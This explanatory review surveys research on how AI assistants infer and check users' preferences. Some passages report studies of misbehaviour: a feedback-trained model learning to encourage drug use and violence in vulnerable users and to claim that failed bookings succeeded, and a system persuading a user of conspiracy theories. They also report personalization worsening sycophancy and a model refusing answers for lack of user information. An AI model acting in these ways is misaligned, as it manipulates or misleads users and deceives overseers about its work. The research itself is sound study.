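The researchers tested language models on 4,320 tasks of this kind, covering apartments, meetings, object allocation and pair matching. In half of the tasks, the model could act at once. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, chose the wrong kind of step in 14% of these but in fewer than 1% of the tasks that required a question or a change to the limits. For Claude 5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, the error rates were 22% and 4%. Both models thus made many more errors when what was missing didn't matter than when it did.

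The instructions caused part of the problem. On a separate set of 540 pairs of tasks, Astra handled both tasks correctly in 76.7% of pairs with the original prompts and in 98.3% when the prompt stated what each kind of response had to contain. A training reward for certainty could plausibly make needless questions more common, though these tests didn't examine one. The tasks are formal puzzles with exact solutions, so they don't show how well the rule works for people who are still forming a preference.

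### Preferences stay the same, whatever the assistant does

Wan and colleagues' update rule doesn't allow the user's type to change, so an early reply counts as much as a recent one. Suppose a pupil asks for stories three times, then gets restless and asks to build something. If each reply is as reliable as in the earlier example, the probability assigned to "stories" reaches 99.9% after the first three requests and falls only to 98.8% after the fourth. The pupil would have to ask to build something three times in all to bring it down to 50%.

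Whether it is reasonable to assume that preferences stay fixed depends on the kind of preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Hunger can change a want within hours, while values shift over a lifetime or between generations. Treating someone's values as fixed is reasonable in a ten-turn conversation. The assumption is less reasonable for moods, or when an assistant stores a profile and reuses it months later.

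The assistant may also change the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual decision problem to include this possibility. In its model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions make up a cognitive state θ. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function for judging those actions.

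In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories loses 100 on the first step, breaks even on the second and gains from the third onwards. Its best policy in any interaction longer than two steps is therefore to convince him of the theories.

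Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts, and find a weakness in each.

| Evaluation that counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can favour changing the person, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system changed them |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still favour changing the person |
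| The one they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on it, and can still favour harmful influence |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's at the next step only | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One that the developer considers correct | Requires a moral judgement, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
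| Every one the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | May permit only inaction |

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

A grounded reward involves the same choice, because its label can record a pupil's preference at the start or the end of the conversation. Suppose half a class prefers stories, the other half prefers hands-on work, and a persuasive teacher wins everyone over to hands-on work. The teacher hasn't misled the user model, as one who shows controlling behaviour would, because the pupils really have changed. If the user model assigns "hands-on" a probability of 100% for every pupil, its average accuracy is 50% against their original styles and 100% against their styles at the end. Labels from the start discourage this kind of persuasion, but they also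 penalise a teacher who helps a pupil discover that she enjoys experiments, whereas labels from the end reward both.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training a model on users' reactions can teach it to manipulate those users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

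In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify and exploit these users while still giving the rest appropriate advice, even though it wasn't specifically rewarded for telling them apart. Identifying vulnerable users may be harder in practice, because their descriptions in the task hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The task tested whether the model could win users' approval, which doesn't require changing what they want.

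The researchers tried adding safety data to the training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They also tried using a language model to filter out harmful conversations, which worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

More recent evidence suggests that information about a user can distort a model's answers even without such training. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without a user's profile and past conversations. On its measures, sycophancy worsened by an average of 61.7% when the models had this information. The tests measured changes in the models' answers, so they don't show whether the users' views would have changed.

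### People know what they want and say so

In the lesson example, nine in ten story-lovers mention stories when the teacher asks, so the answer is strong evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how closely people's stated priorities match what they reward in AI responses. It uses PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants in the analysis first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was for an AI model's responses to have qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models responded to the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 responses from 21 models.

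The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored an answer when a feature increased by one standard deviation. It compares answers to the same prompt and holds the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen constant.

| Feature | Difference in score | Related quality in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
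| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Phrases urging caution | +0.05 | Safety |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |

Length had the strongest association of any feature, although the survey had never mentioned it. Participants who gave a quality higher priority also did not detectably reward the text feature meant to represent it. The coefficient linking priorities to scores averaged only 0.08. When the researchers instead rated each model by how other participants had perceived it, the average coefficient was 0.93. People who valued factuality therefore tended to give higher scores to models that others found factual, but knowing this priority was little help in predicting whether they wanted a long answer or a bulleted one.

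This doesn't prove that people lack self-knowledge, because some of the text features were poor measures. For example, phrases urging caution had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues also treat the comparison with other people's perceptions as exploratory, because they added it after writing their analysis plan.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave more. An assistant would therefore probably learn more from asking "Do you want the short version?" than "How much do you value conciseness?" With grounded rewards, if the recorded user type is a list of abstract priorities, training could produce an assistant that recovers the list perfectly but still writes answers of the wrong length.

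A more serious challenge is that personal information hardly improved predictions. A model of the average rater ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible model of the average rater raised it by 1.11.

People differed in how much they cared about length. On a standardised scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. Weights within one standard deviation of the average ranged from 0.06 (hardly caring about length) to 0.40 (caring a lot). But weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02, so a few conversations weren't enough to tell how one person's preferences differed from another's. The participants were rating general-purpose answers in conversations that weren't designed to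 reveal their tastes. An assistant that asks well-chosen questions might do better, and the fair test would be whether it beats a strong model of the average user.

People can also miss what they would care about. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two responses as

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is their attention to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as choosing whichever comes first. Suppose Δ is 2 and η is zero. An attentive person (β = 1) chooses the better response 88% of the time, but a distracted one (β = 0.1) chooses it only 55% of the time. An assistant could mistake that 55% for indifference. Choices alone can't distinguish distraction from indifference, because the choice probabilities depend on β and Δ only through their product. In a case study of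 perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times gave extra information about the size of the difference.

### Questions cost nothing

CURIO's intrinsic rewards include no penalty for the user's effort, so only the task reward and the turn limit restrain the assistant's questioning. Users welcome some questions, as the GATE experiments found, but their patience and attention are limited. In Xing's model, the information in a choice between close alternatives is proportional to β². If a user's attention, and with it β, has halved by the tenth question, the answer carries about a quarter as much information, so asking becomes less useful as the user tires.

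Privacy is a separate concern, because the assistant earns reward for drawing out personal traits. The profiles in Wan and colleagues' fitness task include age, socioeconomic status, personality and physical limitations, and they leave privacy to future research. Information gain doesn't depend on whether the user wanted to disclose something. If the belief in "high income" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.368 nats whether the assistant inferred the income from questions about holidays and neighbourhoods or the user volunteered it.

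Even a refusal to answer can reveal information. Suppose 2% of users have a knee injury, and 30% of them decline to answer health questions, compared with 5% of other users. By Bayes' rule, declining raises the probability that a user has the injury from 2% to 11%. To respect the refusal, the assistant would have to leave its belief unchanged, which a reward for certainty discourages.

Wan and colleagues define the assistant's belief over exercise plans, which helps limit how much users disclose because the assistant has no reason to ask about details that don't affect the plan. The assistant also doesn't need a diagnosis. Answering "Should I avoid suggesting running?" reveals less than answering "What is wrong with your knee?" and may lead to the same recommendation.

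An assistant may misuse what it learns about a user. Wang and colleagues gave each model a user profile, past conversations, or both, then asked questions that didn't require this information. The profile had ten attributes, including health and economic status. On average, irrelevant use of personal details worsened by 45.9%, and the narrowing of suggestions to options associated with the user's profile worsened by 41.7%. The researchers deliberately included past conversations on related topics to elicit this misuse, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

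The formula for the value of information assumes that the assistant ignores irrelevant facts, but Wang and colleagues' models didn't reliably do so. For an actual model, a fact about the user can therefore have negative value, even before counting the user's time.

### What the mathematics can accommodate

Changing preferences need one extra step. With two types and a probability ε that the user switches between turns, the assistant first adjusts its belief to

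b̄(u) = (1 − ε)b(u) + ε(1 − b(u))

and then applies Bayes' rule to b̄. If ε is 0.1, three requests for stories bring the belief to 98.5%, and one request to build something lowers it to 47%, compared with 98.8% when the type can't change. A belief of 0.9 also falls to 0.82 after a turn without evidence, so the assistant has a reason to check again. The difficulty is choosing ε, because a single unexpected reply could be a change of mind or a slip, and simulated users with fixed profiles can't show how often real people switch.

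These methods can account for unreliable answers by changing only the probabilities they assign to each reply. If six in ten pupils, rather than nine in ten, name the style that suits them, the expected information gain from asking falls from 0.368 nats to 0.020, and the assistant should probably find a better question. Estimating how reliable the answers are requires other evidence, such as later behaviour or response times.

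The simplest change is to add a penalty for each question, which the stopping rule from Bıyık and colleagues already includes. An assistant could use a higher penalty for sensitive topics. A developer could base part of the penalty on how often people abandon a conversation after each question. The loss of privacy is harder to estimate because it depends on who later sees the answer.

Preferences that the assistant itself creates or changes are a deeper problem. A developer can include the assistant's utterance in the rule for how the user's type changes, and the assistant's belief about the user may then stay accurate. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, adding a person's preferences to the state doesn't settle which of those preferences should count. Suppose an undecided pupil comes to like whichever style the teacher mentions first, stories or hands-on work with playdough. The teacher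 can end up equally certain and equally correct either way, so a reward for learning about the pupil can't rank the two openings. A test of what the pupil remembers a week later could rank them, but only by how well the pupil learns, which may differ from what the pupil prefers.

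## How can inferred preferences be checked against the user's own?

A user model that gives "stories" a probability of 0.9 may be right about a real pupil, or only about the description that researchers wrote for a simulated one. Checks are stronger when developers invent less of the user. The weakest compare the model's belief with a simulated user's hidden profile. The strongest use real people, who either make choices that the assistant has to predict or read its conclusions about them and correct them.

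### Agreement with a hidden profile

A developer can easily compare the user model's belief with the hidden profile at every turn, and the comparison is exact. A good match shows that the conversation contained enough information to identify the profile and that the user model used that information. It doesn't show that a real person with those traits would have given the same replies.

The match also needs a baseline. In the fitness task, a random choice among the eight plans is right 12.5% of the time, but the plans aren't equally common. Wan and colleagues assign either walking in parks or yoga at home to anyone who is 55 or older or has an injury. They draw ages from 15 to 65, and decide at random whether each user has an injury and whether they enjoy the outdoors. If those draws are even, about 61% of users are 55 or older or have an injury, and an assistant that recommended walking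 to everyone would be right about 30% of the time without asking anything.

The user model for this task starts from different proportions. Until the user mentions their age or health, the published code assumes a 25% probability that they are older or injured. It therefore initially rates jogging or hiking most likely, at 18%, although the true share is nearer 10%. This error disappears once the user answers, because the user model treats a stated fact as certain. For the same reason, a misread answer can leave the right plan with a probability of zero.

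### When a confident belief is wrong

A user model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives users a 0.9 probability of being a certain type, nine in ten of them should be that type. To check this, a developer groups predictions with similar probabilities and counts how many were correct.

Suppose pupils are evenly split between two learning styles. When the teacher asks, nine in ten simulated pupils name the style that suits them, but only six in ten real pupils do. The user model still uses the simulated rate, so whenever a real pupil mentions stories, it gives "stories" a probability of 0.9. Among 100 such pupils, only 60 prefer stories.

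The average log accuracy (higher is better) and the Brier score (lower is better) measure the damage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the pupil is a story-lover and 0 if not.

| Probability given to "stories" | Brier score | Average log accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

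The overconfident model does worse on both scores than a model that ignores the pupil and always answers 0.5. A short trial of both activities might reveal the right style nine times in ten, which would raise the chance of a suitable lesson from 60% to 90%. But a teacher who trusts this model would skip the trial, believing the chance is already 90%.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because when the styles are equally common, a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. The Brier score and log accuracy also reward a model for telling users apart, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.085 over 1,054 predictions of a negotiating partner's priorities, which can come in six orders. If the score averages the squared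 errors over the six orders, treating them as equally likely would give 0.139. If it adds the errors up, the same guess would give 0.833, and 0.085 would be a far more impressive result.

### Does the belief improve with each reply?

A good user model should also become more accurate as evidence accumulates. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with simulated travellers whose preferences they knew exactly. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which the traveller chose. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there were 624 possible sets of preferences. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

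The task is small enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly, which gives an upper limit on any assistant's performance. Choosing at random would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
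| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the eight untrained models improved little after the first round. Neither written reasoning nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. The tested models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are no longer current, so the percentages may understate what newer ones can do.

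The models learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong, especially in early rounds. One plausible reason is that an early correct answer often depends on preferences the traveller hasn't revealed, so a model that imitates it learns to commit without evidence. The program's guess depends only on what the traveller has chosen so far. Grounded training can therefore make a model more certain than the conversation justifies, even when the labels are true.

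A model can recommend the right flights and still hold the wrong belief about why they are right. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained Gemma models with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a belief from a model's internal activity. The model trained on the program's guesses chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Its decoded beliefs were also closer to the program's. But the similarity between a model's decoded beliefs and the program's did not predict how closely their choice probabilities matched. Both models also put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did. So a developer can't treat a model's probability for its recommendation as calibrated, even when its recommendations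 are good.

### Does the assistant use what it has learned?

Success on a task that depends on the user's profile, such as recommending the right exercise plan, tests both what the agent believes about the user and how it acts on that belief. For the fitness task, Wan and colleagues also tested a scripted agent that asks about the relevant attributes in order and applies the rule that defines the correct plan. The script succeeded 88% of the time and the best policy trained with CURIO 87.5%, so this test could hardly have shown further improvement. The script's failures presumably came from simulated users who answered inconsistently or from answers that the language model misread.

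Conversations usually continue after the assistant has identified a preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether models still follow a preference later. For example, a user mentions disliking jazz and, after an unrelated conversation, asks what to do in New Orleans. A generic answer to each question would probably violate the preference. The test has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics. Each preference appears in three forms: a direct statement, a choice between options, and a passing remark in a longer conversation.

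Without a reminder, most models followed a directly stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns. The table shows results for one topic, restaurants for travellers. In the columns marked "reminded", the prompt included a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminded | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
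| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder contains no information about the user, so much of the failure at ten turns came from not using a preference that was still in the transcript. A multiple-choice version of the test supports this. Without a reminder, and at about the same distance from the preference, six models picked the one suitable option out of four between 42% and 74% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, but these results are still far above those for written answers. A developer who only quizzed a model about the user could therefore conclude that it was personalising well when its ordinary answers ignored the user's preferences.

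Reminders led some models to invent preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. After training on 80% of the topics, Mistral 7B followed preferences on the remaining topics more often than it had with any of the prompting methods. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's assistants. The design is still useful because it tests recognizing a preference separately from following it.

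An assistant can also start by respecting a preference and then drift away from it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to favour one of two opposing values, such as personal freedom and security, and had a simulated user push for the same value or its opposite. Without instructions, the models leaned towards personal freedom. When both the instructions and the user favoured security, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B still moved back towards personal freedom by 1.25 points on a standardised scale between the first and tenth turns. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can infer values, because the researchers supplied them. But it suggests that developers should check the last turn of a conversation as well as the first, and include users whose preferences conflict with the model's own tendency.

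### A model as judge

Rules written in code can score a choice of exercise plan, but not a lesson or a restaurant recommendation. Researchers therefore often have a language model judge these, which adds the judge's errors to the assistant's.

In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer respected the user's preference. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found that 5% were wrong. An error rate of that size hardly affects a comparison between 50% and 98%. It matters more for scores near zero, because if the judge wrongly accepted one bad answer in 20, an assistant that never followed a preference would still score 5%.

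The quality scores for Wan and colleagues' lessons have a different problem. Gemini judged quality by the same instructions that were used to produce the comparisons behind the task reward, so a high score shows that training achieved its target but can't reveal a fault in the target. If the instructions give too much weight to pupil participation, the reward model will learn to do the same, and Gemini will score the resulting lessons highly. The instructions also include criteria other than whether the pupil understood the topic, so a lesson could score well without teaching anything.

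This circularity favours the baseline, which trained only for the task reward. It makes the good quality score for differential log accuracy somewhat more convincing, since that teacher beat the baseline at what the baseline was trained to do. It doesn't explain the gains in personalisation, because Gemini had different instructions for judging it. But the personalisation judge received the pupil's hidden style, which the accuracy-based rewards also used, so its judgements are another, less exact comparison with the simulator's profile.

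Judgements of personalisation and quality can differ widely. In one version of the paper, the entropy-trained teacher won only 0.5% of personalisation comparisons with the baseline for pupils who love stories, because it insisted on hands-on work, but it won 65.5% of quality comparisons for the same pupils. Its overall quality score was 64.75%, compared with 57.5% for differential log accuracy, the best of the accuracy-based rewards. The other version reports a quality score of 27% for the entropy-trained teacher. Because the results vary so much between versions, it would be unwise to rank these teachers by quality.

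A developer could avoid this circularity by using another company's model as the judge, with newly written instructions, and by having people rate a sample of lessons without knowing which teacher produced them. The verdict format also needs attention, because Gemini had to name the better lesson and then give its reason in the same sentence, so it couldn't weigh the reasons in writing before choosing.

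### New users and more realistic simulators

An assistant may do well with its training users because it has memorised them. Testing it on new profiles can rule this out, and the CURIO policies passed that test in the fitness task. The test can't detect whether the assistant has learned the habits of the model that plays the users, because the same model also plays the new ones.

The published lessons clearly show those habits. In two of them, on the circulatory and respiratory systems, the teacher trained with differential log accuracy opens by offering a hands-on activity. Both times, the simulated pupil replies that it isn't sure and that "I usually learn better through stories or games," and its next reply is also identical in both lessons. Two examples can't show how common this is, but a policy trained on the same sentences thousands of times may learn to draw out those sentences rather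 than to understand pupils. The simulated fitness customers are instructed to stick to their backstory and keep their answers short, so they are also more consistent and cooperative than many people.

Changing the simulator exposes some of these dependencies. InfoPO kept its performance when a stronger model simulated the user, and BED-LLM kept its advantage when one model asked the questions and another answered them. But language models may share habits that people lack, so testing with several simulators can't show that any of them resembles a person.

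Another option is to make the simulated users less reliable. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some of the travellers' choices with random ones. One random choice made no significant difference to how often the trained Gemma models agreed with the Bayesian program, but three reduced agreement. This is a useful test of occasional slips, but people also make consistent errors. If someone always forgets to mention a fear of flying at night, more rounds of conversation won't average out the error.

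To test directly whether a simulator is realistic, a developer could give people and the simulator the same profiles and questions, then compare their replies. The developer could also check whether the user model's predicted probability for each reply matches how often people give it. If simulated story-lovers mention stories nine times in ten, but people given the same profile do so only six times in ten, the developer has found the cause of the user model's overconfident belief before deploying the assistant.

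### People with assigned preferences

Researchers can also replace the simulated user with a person and still know the right answer, by assigning that person's preferences. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) paired online workers for a flight-booking game. One worker played the customer and received a hidden list of preferences, with a weight between −1 and 1 for each of eight features such as airline and price. The other played the assistant. In each of up to six rounds, the assistant had to pick the customer's best flight out of three or ask for a description of it. Both players lost points for a wrong choice and earned more when the assistant chose correctly without asking, so customers had a reason to describe their general preferences as well as the best flight in that round.

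The researchers collected 2,568 descriptions from 813 games. Some identify a single flight by its price, while others express a general preference, such as "anything but american". Many do both, like a request for "one stop that is short". A customer who asks for the cheap JetBlue flight may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to identify the flight.

Lin and colleagues' model considers both possibilities. It treats a description as partly a way to obtain the right flight now and partly a statement of taste:

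p(description | preferences) = α p_action + (1 − α) p_taste

p_action is the probability that a customer would use these words to identify their best flight, p_taste is the probability that they would use them to describe their preferences, and α sets the balance between the two. The model uses this formula and Bayes' rule to update its belief about all eight weights. The researchers set α to 0.5 and tested the resulting preferences on 1,000 new sets of three flights.

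After up to six descriptions from a real person, the combined model picked the customer's best flight 59.1% of the time. A model that used only the chosen flights reached 52.8%, and one that used only the statements of taste reached 57.8%. The combined model did about as well as a model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the rest, which would be right 60.2% of the time.

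Part of the difficulty is that people mostly mentioned their most extreme preferences and repeated them in later rounds, so each new description revealed less. But their flight choices kept providing new information about the features they hadn't mentioned. A simulator that reveals a new fact whenever the assistant asks wouldn't reproduce this pattern.

The evaluation probably overstates the method's performance, because the researchers tested it on the 91 games with the highest scores, where the players had understood each other best. The customers also had unusually clear preferences, since these were assigned as weights they could look up. Some customers had to act on a preference for expensive flights with many stops. This design can test whether a model can interpret human language but not whether customers know what they want. Lin and colleagues leave people's real preferences to future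 work.

### People with their own preferences

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, by Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), compares assigned preferences with people's own. Their method, UserAlign, starts with a pool of 20 answers to a question about food, or 40 images. It repeatedly asks the user to choose between the current favourite and the candidate that could still beat it by the most, given the user's choices so far. UserAlign addresses the same problem of choosing informative questions, but it doesn't calculate information gain or train the language model.

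The researchers recruited 960 people. Half played a briefly described persona and half followed their own taste. After 10 comparisons for food or 20 for images, each participant judged the selected answer against the model's default, without knowing which method had selected it. The table shows how often participants preferred the selected answer.

| Task and preferences | UserAlign's comparisons | Random comparisons |
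|---|---|---|
| Food, persona | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food, own taste | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, persona | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, own taste | 82.4% | 79.2% |

An answer drawn at random from the pool beat the default only 42% to 47% of the time, so both methods clearly learned something about what people liked. The advantage of choosing the comparisons carefully is less certain. For images, it shrank from 8.5 percentage points with a persona to 3.2 with people's own taste, which is less than the standard error of about 5 points. A study using only personas would have overestimated how much UserAlign's choice of comparisons helps.

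Real people may contradict themselves more than people who are playing a part. UserAlign eliminates every candidate preference that conflicts with any of the user's answers, so a careless click could rule out the right one. Pădurean and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume consistent answers in short sessions about a single task, because people usually know what they want in that setting. Their trial can't show how long the preferences last, because participants gave their final verdict on the same question a few minutes after the comparisons.

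A stronger test would have people talk to an assistant and return a week later to choose between new options. Before they chose, the assistant would record a probability for each option without showing it to them. A developer could then measure calibration without knowing anyone's hidden type, by checking whether people pick the options given 80% about 80% of the time. The assistant should also predict better than a model of the average user and an assistant that asked random questions. Otherwise, a good score might not be due to the conversation.

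The test should repeat some of the choices, because nobody can perfectly predict someone who chooses inconsistently. Suppose a person picks their preferred option 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. They will make the same choice twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Even an assistant that knew their preference would be right only 90% of the time, so a score of 85% would be close to the limit.

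Language models played the users in the tests of CURIO, InfoPO and CIGAsk, so those tests couldn't compare inferred preferences with a real person's own. Geishauser and colleagues trained their dialogue system with an information reward and tested it with human volunteers. But the volunteers rated whether each dialogue had succeeded and how well the system had behaved, which doesn't test whether the system's belief matched their later choices. None of these results shows that an information reward makes an assistant better at learning real people's preferences. GATE and the system by Handa and colleagues learned from real people, but neither trained its language model with such a reward.

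### Letting the user read the profile

An assistant can also show users what it has concluded about their preferences and let them correct it. Only this check lets them object to the categories themselves. For example, a pupil who learns best from diagrams can't express that by choosing between stories and playdough, but can say that neither description fits.

Users need to be able to read a profile before they can check it. Hyk and Saisubramanian's system stores its conclusions as plain English rules, which the user can accept or reject through the decisions they lead to. Other researchers train models to write out their beliefs. The negotiation model in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* outputs its probabilities for the partner's priorities along with its message. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model learns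 from a Bayesian program that asks questions and makes recommendations, including of films. One version of the training data includes the program's belief before each action, so the trained model can write out its own belief.

A written belief is useful to the user only if the assistant acts on it. Sin and colleagues' agents sometimes listed two possible answers and then guessed one anyway. If an assistant's behaviour doesn't follow from its profile, a user could correct the profile and see no change in the recommendations. A developer can test this by editing one line of the profile and checking whether the recommendations that should depend on it change while the others stay the same.

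People may also approve a profile that would fit almost anybody, such as "You like clear answers but sometimes want more detail." One safeguard is to show each user their own profile and a stranger's without revealing which is which. If users accepted their own profile 80% of the time and the stranger's 70% of the time, only the difference of 10 percentage points could be credited to the assistant's inferences. Omissions need a separate test, because a user who reads a list of correct statements may not notice that their most important preference is missing.

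A person may agree with a profile that doesn't predict what they will choose. In the PRISM data, people's stated priorities poorly predicted which answers they rated highly, and reading a description of oneself could influence a preference that is still forming. A specific consequence is probably easier to judge than a trait. The assistant could ask a traveller whether they would still want JetBlue if another airline were $50 cheaper, instead of asking them to confirm "prefers JetBlue". The answer would show whether the traveller likes the airline or had only named it to identify a flight, and the assistant could check the answer against the next booking.
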